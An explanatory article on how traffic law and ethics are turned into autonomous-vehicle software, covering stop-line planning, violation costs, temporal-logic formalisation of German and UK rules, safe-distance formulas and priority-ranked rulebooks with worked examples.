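# Encoding traffic rules and ethics in autonomous vehicles, and why the resulting driving can surprise people

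## How a rule becomes part of a vehicle's decision

An autonomous vehicle's software does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, and no human driver is responsible for it. Companies already run these vehicles as taxis in a number of cities, among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The traffic laws in those cities are written for people who can recognise a funeral procession, understand a police officer's wave and notice when a rule has stopped making sense. Software can do these things only to the extent that somebody has built them in. Before a law or moral principle can affect where the car goes, someone has to turn it into a formula, a priority, a numerical penalty or a set of training examples. Each conversion can change what the rule means, and the car may then drive in a way that surprises the people around it.

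### A car nears a stop sign

The rules for stop signs are among the plainest in traffic law. Under *Section 22450* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), a driver who approaches a stop sign at an intersection must stop at the limit line, the line painted across the lane. If there is no limit line, the driver must stop before the crosswalk on the near side. If there is no crosswalk either, the driver must stop at the entrance to the intersecting road.

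In the traditional design, a car deals with this in three stages. First, perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects and their positions: a sign, a line, a cyclist, a van coming from the left. Many systems also carry a detailed map on which people have already marked the signs and lines. Prediction software then estimates what the cyclist and the van will do over the next few seconds. Finally, planning software, called the planner, chooses the next trajectory, which is a path and the vehicle's speed at each moment along it. The cycle repeats many times a second.

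Traffic law affects how the software predicts other people's behavior, before the planner chooses what the vehicle will do. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey methods for building law into driving software and point out that prediction usually assumes other people obey the rules. If a van is approaching a stop sign, for example, the software expects it to slow down. This assumption is useful most of the time but fails when the van's driver runs the sign, so some researchers train models to predict other drivers' violations.

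The open-source driving software Autoware is a public example of how a planner handles this moment. Its *Stop Line* page describes a module that takes the position of the line from the map and places a stop point a little short of it, allowing for the length of the vehicle. The module sets the planned speed beyond that point to zero, then lifts the restriction once the vehicle has stood still for a set number of seconds. The California section gives no number of seconds and no margin before the line, so an engineer has to choose both.

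Suppose the car halts 0.3 metres short of the stop point, and its controls are so coarse that once it moves it needs half a metre to stop again. Creeping forward would carry it past the point, so another setting makes the module treat a car within a set distance of the point as having stopped there. This is sensible engineering, but "stop at the line" now means something like "stand still for a chosen time within a chosen distance of a chosen point".

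Some cars don't have these separate stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift towards systems in which one large model learns the whole driving task from recordings made by vehicle fleets. Such a model has no specific line of code that contains the rule for stop signs. The paper argues against hand-written rules on the grounds that rare situations never run out, and engineers can spend years adding special provisions for things that human drivers handle without much thought.

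### Five places to put the rule

An engineer can make the stop sign a hard limit, so that the planner discards every trajectory that crosses the line without stopping. The Autoware module achieves roughly the same result by setting the speed to zero. Manas and colleagues explain that any rule that can be written as an inequality, such as "the gap to the car in front is at least so many metres", can work this way. Some planners apply the limit at a higher level and exclude whole manoeuvres, for example by disabling overtaking where the software detects a no-passing zone.

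A cost is gentler. The planner gives every candidate trajectory a score, and breaking the rule makes the score worse by an amount that depends on how badly the trajectory breaks it. A number of this kind is a violation metric, with zero meaning full compliance. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) uses a cost that behaves approximately like

cost = [max(0, z/σ)]²

where z is the size of the breach and σ is a scale fixed for each rule. For a speed limit, z is the planned speed minus the permitted speed. A car at or below the limit pays practically nothing. With σ set at 2 metres per second (a figure chosen only for illustration), an excess of 1 metre per second costs 0.25 and an excess of 4 costs 4, so four times the speeding is sixteen times as expensive. The planner will still speed if it gains enough elsewhere in the score.

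To encode rules by priority, the engineer writes a test for each rule and then ranks the rules. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked this way, each with a violation metric. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 such tests, each with a priority level. Under its stop-sign test, a car breaks the rule when it is less than 5 metres from the sign and moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. Taken by itself, this test is an odd translation of the traffic rule. A car braking smoothly to stop at a line beside the sign is still moving faster than that at four metres out, so it breaks the rule unless a separate condition on when the rule applies prevents this. A car that creeps past the sign at 0.4 metres per second never breaks the rule, even though it doesn't stop.

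The rule can also enter the vehicle's decision through training examples. In imitation learning, engineers train a driving model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. If those drivers stopped at stop signs, the model should pick up the habit without anyone stating the rule. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, note that the model learns compliance only implicitly and that the recordings contain few situations in which a particular rule matters. Developers can add a training stage that uses a reward function to score the model on obeying stated rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does this with parts of the UK Highway Code. Before that stage, the model trained on demonstrations broke one of the chosen rules nearly every time.

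Finally, a rule can serve as a check outside the planner. A compliance monitor is software that compares driving with formal rules, which are stated precisely enough for a computer to decide whether the driving obeys them. Manas and colleagues describe monitors that examine a trajectory before the car follows it and reject it if it breaks a rule. Other monitors examine the drive afterwards. They cannot prevent violations, but they provide a record and let developers count failures in simulation. Smirnova and colleagues do this with an automatic checker for each of 34 traffic signs.

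Developers combine these methods freely, and on an empty road an observer may be unable to tell which one a car uses. The methods lead to different behaviour when no good lawful option exists. Suppose a van has broken down in the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line. A car that treats the line as a hard limit waits until the van is gone. If crossing the line only carries a penalty, the car goes round once the penalty for waiting is larger. Under a priority order, it goes round if a higher-ranked rule requires it. An imitation model does something like what drivers did in its recordings, if those recordings include a broken-down van.

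### Law, custom and ethics

So far "rule" has meant traffic law, which is written by legislators and enforced by police and courts. Drivers also follow informal custom, the habits that people in a place expect of each other. An ethical principle is a claim about what road users owe one another, whether or not any law or custom supports it. The three overlap a great deal, and stopping for a child in the road satisfies all of them.

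Law, custom and ethics can also conflict. Law and custom conflict at a four-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign. Human drivers settle who goes next partly by edging forward, and doing so too early can be a violation. Manas and colleagues raise the possibility that a car that never edges forward could wait there indefinitely, because other drivers expect a little assertiveness. Law and ethics conflict when the only way to avoid hitting someone is to swerve into the wrong lane. Custom and ethics conflict on the many streets where drivers do not stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, and the pedestrian, who has the most to lose, has learned to wait. A car that copies local drivers will not stop either.

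One approach is to rank the rules. The original rulebook proposal, as Manas and colleagues summarise it, ranks ethical considerations such as not harming pedestrians above traffic law, and local conventions such as taking turns at a merge below it. That order seems reasonable for most cases, but it leaves open who had the authority to choose it and what counts as an ethical consideration.

### Words that leave room for judgment

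The stop-sign section is unusually precise about where to stop. Much of traffic law relies on open-textured terms, such as "reasonable" or "safe distance", which require judgment to apply. For example, Dutch law requires drivers to stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that they cannot reasonably do so.

Legal philosophers have long argued about such words. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits a 1958 debate between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller over an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that a rule like this has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, which might include a bicycle. Fuller answered with the counterexample of a working military truck set up in the park as a war memorial, and argued that a rule's words never settle a case by themselves. If Hart is right, an engineer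 can encode the core and needs help only with the uncertain cases. On Fuller's view, even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose, so a formula built from the wording alone can give the wrong answer in those too.

Legislators have decent reasons to write this way. They cannot list every situation a driver will meet, especially ones nobody has imagined yet. A loose word is also easier to draft than an exact one, and it lets politicians who disagree pass the law and leave the dispute to the courts. How open a term is can change over time. *The challenge of open-texture in law* models openness as a lever moved by several forces, including the resources people bring to challenge a definition. Because a court ruling can settle a word's meaning and a new case can reopen it, an encoded rule may go out of date even if the statute's text stays the same.

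German law requires a "sufficient distance" to the vehicle ahead, but an engineer needs a number. A common rule of thumb in Germany is half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. Another familiar guide, a two-second gap, gives about 56 metres at the same speed. A human driver will not notice the difference, but a planner has to use one figure or the other, and a monitor set to 56 metres will report a violation by a car that keeps to 50.

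### When the car does something unexpected

An expectation mismatch occurs when a vehicle does something other than what another road user reasonably predicted. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, their guidance on vehicle safety, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf stress that mismatches occur in both directions. They note that developers build in expectations that real people do not meet, and that people form wrong ideas about the car. The stop sign illustrates three ways the car can surprise someone.

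Someone may have encoded the rule wrongly. In Autoware's maps, a stop line drawn in the right place does nothing by itself. Autoware's mapping instructions explain that a separate rule element has to refer to the line, and without that element the stop-line module ignores it. A mapper who forgets this step produces a car that drives through a perfectly visible painted line. (One could call this an error about the scene instead, since it concerns what is on the street. It seems better to count it as encoding, because a person wrote it down before the drive began.)

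A correctly encoded rule can also surprise people when they don't follow it themselves. The car stops fully and waits its set number of seconds, while the driver behind, who is used to seeing others slow down and roll through, expects it to be moving already. Some developers try to address this with more rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, includes a category of rules meant to make the car easier for others to predict, and its discussion of busy intersections warns that hesitation can cause confusion.

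The remaining source of surprise is a misread scene. The rule is correct and everyone follows it, but the software misses a temporary sign at roadworks or mistakes a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement for a real one. Autoware's page on traffic lights lists this as a limitation of its rule-based method, which depends heavily on accurate detection.

The driver behind can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the car seems to have stopped, or failed to stop, when it should have done the opposite. But the cases need different remedies. A badly encoded rule needs rewriting, and a misread scene needs better perception. When the car is right and drivers' habit is wrong, somebody has to decide whether the car or the habit should change. Records of the drive help to distinguish the cases only to a point, because a monitor that relies on the car's own perception will record full compliance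 at a sign the car never saw.

### Five views and four disputes

Researchers and companies disagree about what engineers should encode. Some want to write the traffic code in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always", "until" and "within three seconds", so that a computer can check whether a drive was lawful. Supporters of rulebooks expect rules to conflict however well they are written, so they focus mostly on ranking them by priority. Others encode a duty not to cause crashes, expressed as minimum distances and required reactions, and leave out most of the traffic code. Those who start from the ethics of risk want to limit how a car may divide danger among its passengers, pedestrians and everyone else, even on ordinary drives without a crash. Advocates of learned driving want a model to learn both the rules and unwritten customs from human behaviour.

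Four disputes cut across these views. The first is whether a law keeps its meaning when it is translated into a formula. Two teams separately translated the same two Nevada traffic laws and produced different formal rules, which gives reason to doubt that it does. The second is whether anyone can encode exceptions and human instructions, such as a police officer's hand signal that overrides a green light. Recalls of robotaxis (driverless taxis) have made this a practical matter. The third is whether a rule-following car is harder to predict. A fleet that behaves identically every time should be easy to learn, but a car that follows rules everyone else bends will keep surprising people. The fourth is when a car may break a traffic rule, and whether its developer, a regulator or a court should decide.

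## Writing the traffic code in formal logic

Since at least 2015, Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has been translating traffic law into formulas. Its early work covered parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and later papers covered the German traffic code. Klemens Esterle and colleagues have done similar work at fortiss, a research institute in the same city. Both groups think engineers should formalize the traffic code rule by rule.

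In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues argue that autonomous vehicles remove one reason for wording traffic rules loosely. Courts have to judge accidents on little evidence, and a rule requiring a gap of exactly 31 metres is of little use when nobody knows whether the gap was 28 or 35. An autonomous vehicle records the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, so a court could apply an exact rule to the record. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover situations that legislators failed to foresee.

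Liability is another motive. In 2016 Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff claimed in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that a vehicle which always complies with traffic rules should not be liable for any accident. Courts may well disagree, but a manufacturer still can't show that its car kept a "sufficient distance" until somebody has said how many metres that is. A formal rule can also be used to check any planner, whether hand-written or a large learned model, because the check needs only the trajectory.

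### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "a pedestrian is on the road". It combines them using "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and adds a few operators for time. "Always" means that a statement holds at every moment from now on, and "eventually" means that it holds at some moment, now or later. "Until" means that one statement has to stay true up to the moment when another becomes true.

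A review of the field by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, gives an example: always, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the sidewalk. In symbols this is

G(por → (sd U pos))

where G is "always", the arrow is "if ... then", U is "until", and the three short names stand for "pedestrian on road", "slowing down" and "pedestrian on sidewalk". The standard "until" is stricter than the English word, because the second event has to happen at some point. A pedestrian who sat down in the road and stayed there would make the formula false, however slowly the car went.

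Linear temporal logic, the basic form of temporal logic, deals only with the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds durations, so an engineer can write "comes to a stop within five seconds". Signal temporal logic works directly with measured quantities and can give a score for the margin by which a car obeyed or broke a rule, as well as whether it obeyed. Under a speed limit of 50, a car whose speed peaked at 47 scores plus 3, and one that reached 54 scores minus 4. A planner can use that score as a violation metric by treating every positive value as zero.

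### From the statute to a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues first collect the legal duties for German motorways from the national traffic regulation (the StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and the advice of lawyers. Some provisions cannot be checked directly against a vehicle's trajectory. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) points out that many clauses of the UK Highway Code concern the driver's decision making. For example, before overtaking, a driver should "not assume that you can simply follow a vehicle ahead which is overtaking". A recording of positions and speeds does not show what a driver assumed, so an engineer has to replace the assumption with something observable.

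The vague terms in traffic rules also need precise definitions. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues worked on the German overtaking rule with robot-law specialists from Würzburg. They distinguish "codification", which puts the structure of a rule into logic, from "concretisation", which settles what its words mean on the road. German law forbids drivers to endanger anyone behind them when they pull out to overtake. According to the case law and legal commentary, a following driver may have to slow down, as long as he can do so safely. The team therefore translated "not endangered" as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle behind.

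The numbers used to formalize traffic rules come from sources with very different authority. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle's. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found a court ruling that set the difference at 10 kilometres per hour for trucks, and they used the same figure for cars because they had no other. They found no usable legal figure for "dense traffic", which suspends several rules. In their tests, they counted traffic as dense when eight or more vehicles were within 20 metres.

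The engineers then define predicates, which are small tests on the recorded scene. The map divides each lane into short pieces with a left and a right edge. Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if the rectangles they cover touch at least one common lane, so a car halfway through a lane change counts as being in both. A car "cuts in" if it touches more than one lane, shares one with the autonomous vehicle and points towards that vehicle's lane. "Congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are travelling at no more than 10 kilometres per hour.

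Finally, the engineers combine the predicates into a formula. Esterle and colleagues write every rule in the form "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds", and put the exceptions in the premise. Other logics are built specifically to handle exceptions. Maierhofer and colleagues keep a plain-language version beside each formula so that lawyers can compare the two. To judge a drive, software works out which predicates are true at each moment of the recording and passes the results to a program that evaluates the formula. *MakSafe* (2026) criticises many of these methods for checking separate moments without modelling the space that vehicles occupy continuously. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres between samples taken a tenth of a second apart.

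Small choices in the formula matter as much as the numbers. German law tells an overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues wrote this as a rule that the car merges back if and only if it is safe. Read strictly, this makes it a violation to stay in the left lane a moment longer, even with another slow lorry just ahead. Esterle and colleagues kept only the requirement that the car not merge back before it is safe.

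All this takes time, and the published sets of rules are small. The Munich group's motorway paper sets out nine rules and its intersection paper five. For *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Collenette, Dennis and Fisher went through the whole UK Highway Code by hand and produced 313 machine-readable rules. They managed this largely by leaving the car to interpret vague terms. One rule switches the headlights on when the car assesses visibility as "seriously reduced", but omits the Highway Code's suggested threshold of about 100 metres.

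### The safe-distance rule, worked through

Section 4(1) of the StVO requires a driver to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer and colleagues add a provision for drivers who squeeze into the gap. The autonomous vehicle then has a fixed time, 3 seconds in their tests, to restore the distance. Their formula, with slightly shortened names, is

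G( same-lane(ego, other) ∧ in-front(ego, other) ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut-in(other, ego) ∧ P(¬cut-in(other, ego)) ) ⟹ safe-distance(ego, other) )

"Ego" is the autonomous vehicle and "other" is any other vehicle. The software evaluates the formula once for each vehicle in sensor range. G means "always", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⟹ means "if ... then". O[0,3] means "at least once in the last 3 seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A cut-in starts when the other vehicle is cutting in now but wasn't at the previous moment. The full formula means that whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and didn't start cutting in during the last 3 seconds, the autonomous vehicle must keep a safe distance from it.

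The gap has to be longer than

d = v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + v·t

Here v is the autonomous vehicle's speed and b is the hardest it can brake, so v²/(2b) is the distance it needs to stop. The speed of the vehicle in front is w and its hardest braking is c, so w²/(2c) is the distance it travels while stopping. The last term is the distance the autonomous vehicle covers during its reaction time t. Maierhofer and colleagues set b at 10 metres per second squared, c at 10.5 and t at 0.3 seconds. (The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model uses a related formula.)

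Suppose an autonomous vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). Two seconds into the recording, a car travelling at a steady 28 metres per second starts to move into its lane, 12 metres ahead. The autonomous vehicle slows by 1 metre per second each second for 3 seconds, then stays at 27 metres per second.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Start of cut-in within last 3 s? | Result |
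|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | – | – | no | rule does not apply: other car in next lane |
| 2 | 30 | 12.0 | 16.7 | yes | gap too short, but excused |
| 3 | 29 | 10.5 | 13.4 | yes | gap too short, but excused |
| 4 | 28 | 10.0 | 10.3 | yes | gap too short, but excused |
| 5 | 27 | 10.5 | 7.2 | yes | gap long enough |
| 6 | 27 | 11.5 | 7.2 | no | rule applies and the car obeys it |

The gap hardly changes between 3 and 5 seconds, but the car complies again because its lower speed reduces the gap it needs. If it had stayed at 30 metres per second, the gap at 6 seconds would have been 4 metres instead of the required 16.7, and the software would have reported a violation from just after the fifth second.

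When both cars are doing 30 metres per second, the formal rule requires a gap of only 11.1 metres, while the German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading, gives 54 metres. The formal rule allows the shorter gap because it assumes a very quick reaction and braking near the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. With the 1-second reaction time that Esterle and colleagues used, the required gap would be about 32 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that short reaction times let autonomous vehicles obey the rules strictly without holding up traffic. That may be right, but a human driver who saw a car 11 metres behind at motorway speed would probably think it was tailgating.

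### What intersections add

On a motorway everyone is going the same way, and most rules compare the autonomous vehicle with one or two nearby vehicles. At an intersection the software also has to work out who goes first. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, cover stop signs, traffic lights, the German rule that traffic from the right goes first, priority signs and left turns.

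Each sign gets a priority number. A car going straight on along a priority road has a 5, a car arriving with no sign has a 3, one at a yield sign has a 2 and one at a stop sign has a 1. The car with the higher number goes first, and when the numbers are equal, the car on the right does. The other car must not "endanger" the one with priority, and that word also has to be defined with numbers. In the tests, a car endangers another if it makes the other car brake at 1 metre per second squared or more from within 15 metres. It also endangers the other car if it is still in the space where their paths cross less than a second before the other arrives, or if it enters that space less than half a second after the other has left.

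The yellow light gets a similar treatment. A car must stop if it can do so before the intersection without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres per hour, that takes about 24 metres, so a car closer than that "cannot reasonably stop". The formula uses a "since" operator to refer to the time before the light turned yellow.

The stop-sign rule shows why the time operators are useful. A car that passes the stop line must, at some earlier point, have stood still for 3 seconds with the line no more than a metre ahead. Because the formula requires a past stop, the creeping car that passed the speed test described earlier violates it.

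Maierhofer and colleagues also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trains, police signals, congestion and blocked views, which are much of what makes a city intersection difficult. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, include pedestrians when they formalise rules from the UK Highway Code. They argue that "until there is a safe gap" needs a logic of space as well as time, because "until" is about time but a gap is about space. Their road model has no sidewalks, though, so it treats a pedestrian as a fixed object that is either on the road or absent, and it cannot represent somebody walking towards the kerb.

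### Proof, monitoring and planning

Mehdipour and colleagues distinguish three uses of formal rules. Verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, can never break a rule. Monitoring means checking whether particular trajectories comply with the rule. Synthesis means using the rule to help generate a trajectory.

The Munich papers mostly concern monitoring. Rizaldi and colleagues imagine a black box that stores the movements of the vehicle and those around it, so that an investigator can run the overtaking formulas on the record after a crash. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) covers monitoring during the drive, which is harder for some rules because they refer to the future. One motorway rule forbids the autonomous vehicle from moving into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead on the entry ramp will eventually join the motorway. With a finished recording, the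 software can check whether that vehicle joined, but during the drive it has to rely on a prediction.

The "eventually" in the same rule has no time limit, so it extends to the end of the recording. Under a literal reading, a car that was in the left lane when someone joined from a ramp breaks the rule if it moves to the right ten minutes later. This causes no problems in the tests, where each recording lasts several seconds, but a monitor for whole journeys would need a time limit.

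A planner can treat a formula as a hard limit or a penalty, like any other encoded rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner that looks for the trajectory that violates the rules least, rather than requiring one with no violations.

### How often human drivers break the formal rules

Researchers can use recorded traffic to check how well people follow formal rules. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limits and 95% avoided unnecessary braking, but only 37% obeyed every rule tested. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, barely more than the 63% of vehicles that broke at least one, so few vehicles broke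 more than one rule. Most drivers who sped, for example, kept a safe distance.

The distance rule accepts a gap of 11 metres at 108 kilometres per hour, but the required gap grows quickly when a driver is closing in on the car ahead. At 126 kilometres per hour behind a car doing 90, it is 42 metres. Drivers who come up behind a slow vehicle and pull out late may therefore account for many of the violations, which would help explain the surprisingly high 37% failure rate on distance. However, the rate may understate how many drivers tailgate, because the recordings are short and a driver who behaved well for several seconds may have tailgated a minute later.

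Maierhofer and colleagues tested intersection rules on inD, a similar set of drone recordings, using two German intersections regulated by signs. About 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule. This figure overstates how often drivers obeyed stop signs, because most of the vehicles never passed one, and an "if ... then" rule counts as satisfied whenever its premise is false. The violators mainly rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

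Esterle and colleagues studied dense merging traffic in two scenes from the INTERACTION dataset, one from Germany and one from China. They measured the share of time spent in violation, so their figures aren't comparable with the shares of vehicles above. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in the German scene and 4% in the Chinese one. In both scenes, roughly one lane change in four left an unsafe gap to the vehicle behind.

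These results could mean that people often break the law or that the formulas are stricter than the law, and we can't tell which from the recordings alone. Esterle and colleagues used the recordings partly to find mistakes in the formulas. A violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formula was wrong, and the data did help them correct several predicates. This check is sensible, but if engineers keep adjusting a rule until most drivers pass, they end up encoding what people do instead of what the law requires.

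### What a proof covers

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff proved their safe-distance rule in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They started from the Vienna Convention, which describes a safe distance as one that avoids a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, and worked out how many metres that requires.

The work turned up an easily missed case in which two braking cars collide even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared and reacts instantly. Ten metres ahead is a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. If both brake fully, the rear car would need 56 metres to stop, and the front car would stop 60 metres from where the rear car started. But the cars collide after about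 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving. The safe gap is 12.5 metres. The later motorway formula avoids this case by assuming that the car in front can always brake harder.

The finished checker is "sound and complete", meaning it accepts a gap exactly when the two braking cars will never touch. The proof is still used as a reference. In the version in Isabelle's public archive, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi and Immler (2026) say the checker can be used for legal questions, as a specification for manufacturers, and to check planners while the car is driving.

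But the theorem uses six numbers: the position, speed and maximum braking of each car. It assumes that all six are correct, that each car brakes at a constant rate, and that the rear car reacts instantly. (The 2017 overtaking work added a reaction time.) No sensor can directly measure how hard another car can brake, and as Esterle and colleagues note, braking also depends on the road surface. In the motorway formula, with both cars at 30 metres per second, lowering the autonomous vehicle's maximum braking from 10 to 7 metres per second squared raises the required gap from 11 metres to 30. Overestimating the front car's speed by 2 metres per second makes the software accept a gap of 11 metres when it should require nearly 17.

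The checker can take a range for each value instead of a single figure, which protects against small measurement errors but may make it reject some safe gaps. Ranges don't help with a vehicle that the sensors miss, because the software never evaluates the formula for it. The motorway rules partly address this by limiting speed so that the car can stop within its field of view, but that only covers what lies beyond the sensors' range. Manas and colleagues treat unreliable perception as a central obstacle to legal compliance.

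A proof about one rule also doesn't show whether a car can obey all the rules together. Esterle and colleagues found a conflict in the German code. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must each let one car in. The code doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first. Even if an engineer translates both rules correctly, the car may be unable to satisfy both.

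## Ranking the rules by priority

Engineers who build rulebooks expect clashes like the one between those two German motorway rules. The rulebook approach comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company that later became Motional. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) say that a car's behavior has to account for the limits of its own software as well as the conflicting demands of law, custom and ethics. A specification therefore has to state which rule takes priority. It also has to cover situations in which every option is terrible, because the car still has to act.

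*ScenicRules* describes a real case in which a scooter rider in a bike lane fell onto the road in front of a Waymo vehicle. The car swerved into the lane on its left to avoid hitting the rider, nearly crossing into oncoming traffic. Hardly anyone would have wanted it to stay in its lane. An engineer could add an exception to the lane-keeping rule for this case, but would then need further exceptions for every other combination of rules that might conflict. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* calls that approach cumbersome and often intractable.

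A system can also leave a conflict between rules unresolved. The Highway Code adviser that Collenette and colleagues built does this when two "should" rules conflict, and the car may then obey either one or neither. But the planner still has to choose an action, and people can no longer predict it from the rules.

### Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule

The violation metrics in a rulebook score whole outcomes, meaning the movements of everyone in the scene as well as the car.

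Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour to show why a violation score should reflect how badly a rule is broken. The simplest metric gives 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 if it doesn't. If the limit drops to 45 while the car is doing 60, every trajectory scores 1, including one that brakes at once. Since the speed rule can't separate the trajectories, the choice depends on a lower-ranked rule about making progress, and staying at 60 scores better on that rule.

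Counting the seconds spent above the limit fixes this, because a car that slows down sooner gets a lower score. But ten seconds at 46 still counts as worse than nine seconds at 90. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the time by the largest excess, which gives 10 for the first car and 405 for the second, though a car that touches 90 only for a moment and spends the rest of the nine seconds at 46 also scores 405. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least slow down as much as possible.

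The choice of metric can change which trajectory is preferred, even when the rules keep the same priority order. ScenicRules normally requires the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. Requiring only the car's centre to be there reversed or altered the rulebook's preference for 69 pairs of trajectories.

All these metrics depend only on what happens on the road, not on how the software produced it. Legal theorists such as Henry Prakken distinguish rule-guided behaviour, in which an agent consults a rule when deciding what to do, from rule-governed behaviour, which others can judge by a rule whether or not the agent consulted it. A planner that computes violation scores is rule-guided, while a learned model with no stored rules can still be rule-governed.

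### Four ways past a blocked lane

A rulebook is a "pre-ordered" set of rules. For any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may rank equally, or they may have no ranking relative to each other. The ranking must be consistent, so if safety ranks above lane keeping and lane keeping ranks above comfort, safety ranks above comfort.

One outcome is at least as good overall as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

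Censi and colleagues work through a case in which an obstacle blocks the car's lane. Trajectories a and b stay in the lane, but a ends at the obstacle, while b passes close to it. Trajectories c and d both cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, but d is longer. For simplicity, each trajectory gets either 0 or 1 on each of the first three rules.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
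|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. It places lane keeping and clearance in between, without ranking them against each other.

Trajectory b is better than a because it does worse only on path length and does better on blockage, which ranks higher. Trajectories c and d are also better than a, because their advantage on blockage outweighs crossing the lane boundary and taking a longer path. Trajectories c and d are equal on the first three scores, so c ranks above d because its path is shorter.

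The rulebook doesn't rank trajectories b and c against each other. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and c does worse on lane keeping. Doing better on a higher-priority rule would outweigh either shortfall, but the only such rule is blockage, on which they tie. Trajectories b and d can't be ranked for the same reason. The rulebook therefore rules out only a and d, and a developer may choose either b or c.

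If the developer now ranks clearance above lane keeping, the order from best to worst becomes c, d, b, a, because trajectories c and d beat b on clearance. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order is b, c, d, a. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings on nuTonomy's research platform, a Renault Zoe, with clearance measured as a distance. The planned path stayed inside the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, but crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

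They regard the gap in the first rulebook as an advantage, on the principle that "good specifications specify little". A regulator could fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. But two compliant cars may then respond differently to the same obstacle, and an oncoming driver can't tell in advance which one will swing out.

### Adding to a rulebook without undoing it

Traffic codes in different countries have a lot in common, so Censi and colleagues want developers to start from a shared base rulebook and adapt it to each place. They allow three operations. Priority refinement ranks two rules that the rulebook left uncompared, such as clearance and lane keeping. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

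They prove that each operation preserves every strict preference in the original rulebook, so if b was better than a before, it is still better afterwards. The operations can only change how two options compare if they were previously tied or unranked relative to each other.

This guarantee is useful to a regulator, but it covers only new rules placed at the bottom. For example, a city might add a rule against entering a tram lane and rank it above path length. If c enters the tram lane and d doesn't, d is now better than c, which reverses the original verdict. Local traffic laws will often need to rank above path length or comfort, so whoever adapts the base rulebook has to recheck its earlier verdicts.

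Aggregation also brings weights back into the system. In another experiment, the car had to change lanes near an intersection to get around a stationary vehicle. Censi and colleagues gave equal rank to the penalties for changing lanes too close to the intersection and for turning sharply, then added the two. Changing the weight on the sharp-turn penalty changed the car's path. A ranking settles conflicts between levels, but someone still has to decide how to weigh violations within the same level against each other.

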